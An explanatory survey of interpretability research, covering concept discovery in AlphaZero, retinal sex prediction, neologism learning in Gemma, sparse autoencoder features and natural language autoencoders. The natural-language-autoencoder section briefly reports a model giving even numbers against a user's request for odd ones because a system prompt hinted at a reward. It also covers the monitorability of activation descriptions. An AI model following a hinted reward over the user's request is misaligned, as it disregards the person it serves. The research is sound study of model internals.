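The two studies of Llama are compatible because they looked at different layers. Feucht and colleagues found the addition at layer 18, where probes could not detect a circle of months at the position where the model computes its answer. The circle first appeared there between layers 22 and 25, and Wurgaft and colleagues made their changes at layer 28. The circle therefore holds the finished answer but is not used in the addition. Researchers who tested only the later layer could easily have missed this.

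## Teaching people what a machine has learned

Every code in the last section represented something people already understood, such as a sum, a square on a board or a month. Unnamed concepts are harder to find, but people should be able to learn one from examples and then recognise new cases. Researchers have tried this with chess grandmasters and eye doctors. Others have given a language model a new word for a concept and asked it to define the word.

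### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and replies and selects the most promising one. McGrath and colleagues (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022) found that probes could read many human chess concepts from the network, even though it was never trained on human games.

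In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people do not have. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in its training.

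For each position, they took the line that the search preferred and a line that it rated as worse. They ran both through the network and recorded a layer's activation after every move. Then they looked for a direction *v* that satisfies

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every move *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in the worse line. The method assumes that the preferred line follows a plan, and that whatever motivates the plan is more strongly present throughout that line. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Worse lines that branch off later in the plan add conditions that rule out more directions. The method then picks the remaining direction whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most of the entries to zero.

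Suppose a layer has three units. After the first and second moves, the preferred line gives activations (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 4), and the worse line gives (2, 2, 1) and (3, 0, 2). Unit 1 is the same in both lines. Unit 2 is lower in the preferred line after the first move and higher after the second. Only unit 3 is higher in the preferred line after both moves, so the simplest direction is (0, 0, 1).

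Many directions found this way fit only one position or match an idea that players already know, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether another network could learn the concept each direction represented. They collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same direction separates the preferred line from a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It improved faster on these held-out prototypes than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

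The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, and derived a set of basic directions from each. A concept passed if they could always rebuild it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. A concept that passes is poorly represented in human games, at least as AlphaZero encodes them, but people might still know the idea and seldom reach positions that call for it.

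### Four grandmasters

Four leading grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took the test. Each received a different set of three or four concepts. They first tried to solve four puzzles per concept without help, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

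| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these results imply one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the gain, but the result is much less certain than the published standard error suggests.

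The larger problem is that the human study had no control group. Other grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles and then taken the same final test. If they had improved as much, the gain would not have come from the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for the student network, using a copy trained on random positions. They acknowledge that the lessons may have just prompted the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves, although they think players at this level do that anyway. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues call the human study a proof of concept.

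In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black to advance a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn advance weakens Black's king, though the extra bishop move seems to waste time. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, but would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

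Another puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses to place White's pieces better in the long term, but they admit it is unclear exactly what the plans have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

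The grandmasters evidently understood individual plans, and one explained the purpose of the queen move in ordinary chess terms. There is less evidence that they learned the concept connecting the puzzles. The score only measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a player could have improved without learning the concept, by looking for the kind of strange, quiet move AlphaZero would choose. Researchers could test for this by mixing a concept's prototypes with positions where AlphaZero's move is equally surprising but does not involve the concept, and asking the players to sort them.

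### Telling a patient's sex from the eye

Researchers can test what people have learned about medical images against facts about the patients, rather than against a machine's answers. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted a patient's sex with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen male eye than to a randomly chosen female eye, so guessing would give 0.5. Eye doctors had not known that these photographs revealed a patient's sex.

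Poplin and colleagues also made maps of the regions that influenced the predictions. For sex, the maps mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from smaller and weaker networks trained separately for this purpose. Such a map also shows only where the evidence is. It could highlight the optic disc because of its size, its colour or the vessels that cross it.

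Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the result. Korot and colleagues then reported an AUC of 0.93 in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), using a network that clinicians had built without writing code. It correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the same collection and 78.6% of 252 photographs from another clinic. In the second set, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% when disease affected the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. This suggests that the network relied on the fovea, which the earlier maps had not highlighted.

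Yamashita and colleagues measured about 40 properties of the photographs, chosen from clinical knowledge, and combined the ones that differed between men and women. The combination identified sex with 77.9% accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) objected that some differences could have arisen by chance, because the study tested so many measurements without correcting for their number. They also objected that nothing showed that a network used the same properties.

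Delavari and colleagues instead took their hypotheses from a network. They trained one on 3,306 photographs, made heat maps, and used an algorithm to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions tended to gain thick, tube-like structures that looked like blood vessels, and their optic discs had sharper edges. The researchers used these impressions to list 14 differences to measure. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. On average, male eyes had longer blood vessels with more branches and more branching points. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the area around the optic disc was darker.

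These differences are small. Male eyes averaged 349 branching points and female eyes 333, but eyes of the same sex typically varied by more than 50. If the counts follow a bell curve, choosing the eye with more branching points would correctly identify the male eye in about 58% of male-female pairs.

### Training doctors to see it

Delavari and colleagues then tested 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, each showing one male eye and one female eye, and tried to pick the male eye. After about 15 minutes of training, which consisted of a short presentation on the signs and 50 practice pairs with feedback, they repeated the test without feedback. A network's AUC is also its success rate on random pairs, so it can be roughly compared with people's scores.

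| Who or what chose | Training | Male eye identified |
|---|---|---|
| Network of Poplin and colleagues | 1.8 million photographs | 97% |
| Network of Korot and colleagues | 84,743 photographs | 93% |
| Network of Delavari and colleagues, two test sets | 3,306 photographs | 66% and 73% |
| Ophthalmologists, before training | None for this task | 52% |
| Ophthalmologists, after training | 15 minutes | 66% |
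| Non-experts, before training | None | 52% |
| Non-experts, after training | 15 minutes | 66% |

The ophthalmologists' years of experience gave them no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with research on determining the sex of day-old chicks, a skill that takes professionals years to master. When researchers identified a simple distinguishing feature and explained it to beginners, the beginners soon did as well as the professionals. A network can help with the hard part, which was finding the feature.

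It is less clear that people succeeded by using the five signs. They reached 66% accuracy, but the differences measured in the 400 photographs would allow only about 65% even if each sign carried separate information, and the signs overlap because four of them describe the blood vessels. The test photographs may have been easier than average, or people may have picked up other cues during the practice, when they learned the right answer after each pair. A group that practised with feedback but never heard about the signs would have helped to settle this, but, as in the chess study, there was no such group.

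Delavari and colleagues suggest that people may have adopted everything the researchers had drawn from the network, because their accuracy was similar. But similar accuracy does not show that people and the network used the same evidence. To check, someone would have to darken the area around the optic disc, or add branches to the vessels, and see whether the network's answer changed. Without this test, the five signs are facts about eyes that a network helped to find, but they may not describe what the network represents.

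The signs therefore help people judge the patient, but their relation to the network is uncertain, so they may not predict its output. They also leave most of the larger networks' ability unexplained, since 66% is far below 97%. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* suggests that eyes damaged by diabetes may contain further sex differences that healthy eyes lack.

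### Giving a concept a new word

A language model can take part in its own translation, because it can answer questions. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added an invented word to a language model and then asked the model what it meant. (Other methods produce verbal descriptions directly from a model's activations, without a new word.)

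A language model receives each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues gave their new word an embedding copied from an unrelated word. They froze the rest of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, so that training changed only the new embedding. To teach the model a word for single-sentence answers, they took ordinary questions, added "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and paired each with a one-sentence answer and a normal long one. Training made the one-sentence answer more likely, both relative to the long answer and compared with the original model. Each word had 2,100 training examples, none of which described what the word meant.

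The researchers then asked the model for synonyms or a description of the word. A model can produce a fluent definition of anything, so they checked each definition by putting it into a new prompt in place of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples that the definition closes:

gap closed = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

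The most surprising synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, but when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which is 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. When asked for a tiramisu recipe with a lack answer, Gemma listed three ingredients and added "Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym because to people it seems unrelated to the original word, but it has a consistent effect on models. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt adds that asking Gemma for a single sentence does not produce the same terse tone.

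For longer definitions, they asked the model 12 questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one instruction.

| Concept | New word | Long definition | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
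| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The long definitions did nearly as well as the words, averaging 83% against 92%. But a definition can score well without being accurate. Under the definition for wrong answers, the model should reply with a random word or string of characters, avoid complete sentences, or refuse to engage. Such replies are wrong, and they scored higher than the training examples, but someone who wanted a believable wrong answer would not describe it that way. Gemini may also have based some definitions on the style of Gemma's replies instead of what Gemma wrote about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma used more often while answering the questions.

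Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the word each embedding was copied from. The embedding for short answers was copied from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" was copied from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Asking for a "precise" answer still closed 48% of the gap for short answers, but this can be explained without a hidden machine meaning, since a person asked to be precise might also be brief.

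Plug-in evaluation tests whether a definition works on a model, and it involved no human participants. Someone who learns that "lack" produces short answers can use that rule to predict the model's behavior, but the word is an unfamiliar code for brevity, a concept she already had. The long definitions are easier to understand, but they also describe concepts that the researchers chose in advance.

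Hewitt and colleagues trained another new word that came closer to a foreign concept. Its training data were answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer, a property nobody knows how to describe in ordinary terms. When the prompt contained the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers had the property, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. Many of these answers were short, but brevity didn't fully explain the result. When the researchers asked for answers that were both more probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and the word still did better than the examples, 24% to 11%.

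The plug-in scores cover only the seven familiar concepts. Hewitt notes that nobody has worked out when a model can describe what it has learned from data. Researchers could test whether this word can teach people something new by asking Gemma to define it, giving the definition to readers, and seeing whether they can pick which of two answers Gemini would rate as more probable.

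## Labelled features in language models, and what they leave unexplained

Hewitt and colleagues taught a model new words for concepts they had chosen, and a probe can test only for properties someone has already thought of. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into features, sometimes millions of them, without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. Another language model then writes a label for each feature. Many of the labels are good, but some are wrong, and the features don't capture a sizeable part of the activations.

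### How a sparse autoencoder works

Superposition makes it hard to read a language model's features from single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature values, most of which are zero. Its second half, the decoder, uses those values to rebuild the activation. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the value of feature *i* is

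*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *c*ᵢ)

and the reconstruction is

*x*′ = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the direction the encoder uses to detect the feature, *d*ᵢ is the direction the decoder adds when the feature is active, and *c*ᵢ and *b* are learned offsets. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x*′‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ ‖*d*ᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for every active feature, and *λ* sets the price. (Including the length of *d*ᵢ stops the autoencoder from avoiding the charge with tiny values and very long directions.)

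Without a penalty for using many features at once, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could reconstruct an activation in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless mixtures. Researchers impose this sparsity because a large collection of text covers many topics, but any one word in it involves only a few.

But the penalty can favour a less natural description. In the two-unit layer from the start, an oak was (2, 0), the sum of "tree" (1, 1) and "tall" (1, −1). Using those two features gives a penalty of 1.41 + 1.41 = 2.83, whereas a single "tall tree" feature in the direction (1, 0) gives a penalty of only 2. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reviews the argument that this kind of penalty favours common combinations over simpler features, though newer designs reduce the problem.

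To label a feature, researchers give a language model passages in which the feature was active and ask what they have in common. They then check whether a model can use the label to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The label therefore describes when the feature is active, but not how it affects the output of the model that contains it.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in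 a sample of 10 million tokens.

One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, including the opening of its Wikipedia article in several languages. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they set the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a public demonstration of the same change.

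Another feature is better evidence of generalisation. It responded to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to other errors in code, such as division by zero. Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code. Forcing it to a negative value when the code had a real bug made the model give the output that the corrected code would have produced.

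Templeton and colleagues picked these examples because they were easy to interpret. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text that activates the bridge feature is unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had also found that weaker activations were less specific, with some occurring on text about other San Francisco landmarks, but they argued that strong activations affect the model most. They had more trouble measuring the opposite error, in which a feature stays inactive even though its concept is present.

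### Coffee, coffins and missed examples

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, which have about 32,000 features per layer. One feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" worked as expected. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

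A feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", also responded to "coffin". It seems to detect the token "coff", which begins both words. When the researchers suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The description "the letters *coff*" fits both what activates the feature and what it does, so the feature isn't foreign. The labelling model probably missed this description because coffee is a much more common topic than coffins.

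Other labels failed in different ways. A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own, and one for climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. Ronge and colleagues also took five coffee features from one layer and chose ten terms to suit each label. Only two of the five were the most active feature for their own terms. Because these cases were selected, they show that such errors are easy to find but not how common they are.

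Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured one kind of error more systematically in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor new passages do not explain these misses, because people who compared the missed passages with the feature's real examples rated 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for other real examples.

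By this measure, about 6% of well-labelled features fail to activate on at least half the instances of their concept. The figure for all features could be quite different, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of their original sample, including features that were rarely active.

One known cause of such misses is absorption. If an autoencoder has features for both "math" and "algebra", it can reduce the sparsity penalty by leaving "math" inactive on a passage about algebra and using only "algebra". Larger autoencoders have more of these specific features, which may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in them.

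### Whether features do what their labels predict

Amplifying a feature does not always have the effect its label suggests. When Ronge and colleagues slightly amplified a tennis feature, the model named soccer instead of baseball as its favourite sport. At twice the strength, the model wrote about tennis, then moved on to other sports.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features using the model's weights instead of the text that activates them. They combined each feature's decoder direction with the weights that score every possible next token to find which tokens the feature makes more likely. For about a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models, these tokens formed a coherent group, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

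Liu and Deng then deleted features of this kind in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 while the models processed text. They compared each one with a feature from the same layer that was active at the same position with a similar magnitude but had no coherent group of tokens. Deleting the coherent feature had the larger effect on the score of its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change in score was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the coherent features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

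This is good evidence that the effects are real, although the researchers chose features that point towards particular tokens, so a large effect on those tokens was likely. The experiment also did not test labels based on the text that activates a feature. The remaining three-quarters of features may have effects that no list of tokens would capture, such as changing which words the next layer's attention heads take information from.

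### Dark matter

Even perfect labels would cover only the part of an activation *x* that the autoencoder reconstructs, *x*′. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how much of the error, *x* − *x*′, a linear formula could predict from *x*.

The test helps to separate two kinds of failure. Suppose an activation is the sum of "tree", "dog" and "car" features in three perpendicular directions. If the autoencoder has never learned "car", the error is exactly the car part, which a linear formula can recover with a dot product. If the autoencoder has learned all three but leaves out "car" whenever its value is below 0.3, the error equals the car value when that value is small and is zero otherwise. No linear formula can reproduce this error.

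In autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, linear formulas explained between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, and typically about half. They explained 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger autoencoders left less of the error that linear formulas could predict, as one would expect if they were finding missing features. In the middle layers, however, the remaining error stayed about the same as autoencoders grew, as long as the number of features active at once was fixed. If that trend continues, larger autoencoders alone will never eliminate the error.

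The nonlinear part also seems to contain fewer features that an autoencoder could learn. Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are small. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so both parts contain information the model uses.

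Some of the nonlinear error probably comes from the limit on how many features can be active at once, since the error shrank when that limit was raised. With the limit unchanged, a better procedure for choosing the feature values reduced the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

### Different features from the same data

Autoencoders trained twice on the same data can learn different features, which should not happen if they recover a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They changed only the random starting weights and paired each feature in one autoencoder with its best available counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For autoencoders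 with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. In a smaller model, 42% were shared, and across nine runs, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

People could still interpret many of the unshared features. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the other run had no similar feature. Any single autoencoder therefore misses features that people would understand. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

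Two autoencoders can also reconstruct activations about equally well but learn different features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well, but just 2% of its features closely matched features from the 500-million-token run, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million tokens.

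Some features are much more stable than others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The overlap is higher than in Llama, probably in part because these autoencoders were much smaller. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Deleting them damaged the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

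Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time. They also recovered the plane but divided it differently in each run, so its features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

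Some features that look unstable or meaningless may be parts of an unfamiliar representation. For example, Gurnee and colleagues traced vague line-break features to a single curve.

### What the remainder could be

The features without good labels, and the error that no feature accounts for, could be noise from the autoencoder, familiar features it has not found, or foreign representations. All three are probably present, and different evidence would identify each.

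Noise from the autoencoder should change when researchers retrain it, and should not affect the language model's predictions. Unstable features partly fit this description. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the features reappeared from run to run, but their labels could still score highly, so a high-scoring label is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Dark matter is more than noise in this sense, because the model's predictions get worse without it, but it can still be familiar. If an autoencoder underestimates how strongly a "tree" feature is active, the missing part affects the model and still represents trees.

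Familiar features that one autoencoder misses should appear in larger or more specialised ones. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but O'Neill and colleagues note that Templeton's largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. O'Neill and colleagues trained their own autoencoders on 195,000 medical questions and answers. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variation than general-purpose autoencoders of the same size and left less linear error. One of their features represented infectious mononucleosis. Some of the gain may come from adapting to the format of exam questions, but the result suggests that a good part of the linear dark matter is ordinary content.

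A foreign representation should reappear across runs and across different kinds of autoencoder, and deleting it should change the model's output in a consistent way. Researchers should also be unable to label it even when they examine it together with related features. If a description of the whole group works, the representation was only an unfamiliar code. Otherwise, it may be an unnamed concept. None of these studies put the same feature through all of these checks, and nobody has yet divided the nonlinear error into parts that could be checked. Dark matter may therefore contain foreign representations, but its existence is not evidence that it does.

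Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are best at looking for unknown concepts. They review tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, in which autoencoder features detected concepts no better than a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Wu and colleagues found that prompts and further training steered models better than autoencoder features did. In all these tests, the researchers named the concept in advance. Autoencoders have done better when the task was to find which concepts matter, such as which ones predict how many people will click on a headline.

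But "unknown" here means only that the researcher could not have named the answer beforehand. Peng and colleagues give the example of "surprise", which everyone understands but a researcher might not have expected to predict clicks. The labelling procedure is also biased towards familiar answers, because a language model has to describe each feature in existing words. An unnamed concept would probably receive the nearest familiar label or a low score, much as the letterbox unit did when Network Dissection had no label for it. Researchers looking for unnamed concepts could therefore start with stable features that strongly affect the model but whose labels predict their activity poorly.

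## Translating a language model's activations into words

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, and someone has to label each one. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn a whole activation into words without this labelling. A natural language autoencoder describes the activation in a few short paragraphs, while the Jacobian lens lists the words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Both have revealed information that models had computed but not included in their output. But the paragraphs can contain false statements that training hardly penalises, and the lens's words account for at most a tenth of the variation in a model's activations.

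### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made each autoencoder from two copies of the language model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

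ℒ = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the verbaliser's description of it, *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction of *h* from that description, and E is the average over activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns in the usual way, by small adjustments that reduce the error. Words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so the verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to better reconstructions more likely.

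The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − ℒ / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the autoencoder's error is 0.3, it explains 0.7 of the variance.

The verbaliser at first wrote nonsense, because the model had never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore added an initial training stage. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage alone, the reconstructed activations explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Training the two copies together raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 in three Claude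 models.

The descriptions can reveal things that nobody would have thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples whose prompts someone had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language.

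### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

A description might fit an activation but not predict what the model does next. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

The researchers edited that description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

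Δ = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)

They then added Δ, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's own activation at the line break. About half the time the model switched to the new rhyme, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other completions were garbled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

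The edit had inserted the word "mouse", so Δ may have just made the model more likely to write that word. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the system prompt hinted that even numbers would be rewarded. The user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. They concluded that the description had captured the model's belief about the reward.

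Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the activation influences the model's choice but question whether it is a belief. Editing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, might change the choice in the same way. The result is also fragile, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the model's original preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public interface.

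### Why a good reconstruction can rest on a false description

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to mean what they seem to mean, because a description affects the loss only through how the reconstructor uses it. If the verbaliser wrote "seven blue lamps" for every activation about rabbits, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into a rabbit activation, the loss would be just as low. Copying out the text that the model had just read could also achieve a low loss. In early experiments without the starting stage, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The starting stage, together with a penalty for moving too far from its style, keeps the descriptions in readable English.

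Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished autoencoders' descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. The meaning of the text therefore carries most of the information, and the autoencoders don't seem to use a private code.

Individual statements are less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description wrongly stated that the text referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which is a real source. The verbalisers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which further training did not reduce. Broad themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking anything important by another method.

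Claims about the text can be checked against it, so Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about claims about an activation's function. They imagine a description which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first half may be enough to rebuild the activation, in which case replacing the second half with something false, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. A description can therefore identify an activation without explaining what it does.

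### Testing the descriptions

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured the difference between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully, using an autoencoder that others had released for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder's own reconstructor rebuilt an activation from each of two descriptions, and the test selected the description whose reconstruction was closer to the original. This should favour the autoencoder, because a human reader never sees the original activation.

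The judge preferred the right description in all 320 comparisons when the alternatives described other conversations. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it preferred the unaltered version only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval ran from 47% to 73%, so this preference could be due to chance. Changing one claim moved the reconstruction an average of only 0.06 degrees further from the original activation, compared with about 24 degrees for a description of another conversation.

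The test used only one small model, and the false claims were about the conversation, not the model's reasoning. It also assumed that the original description was true. But the result fits Šekrst and Geld's argument, and claims about reasoning would probably be harder to judge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids the problem of establishing what is true by using artificial stories and marketplaces built from templates, so the researchers know exactly what each activation should contain.

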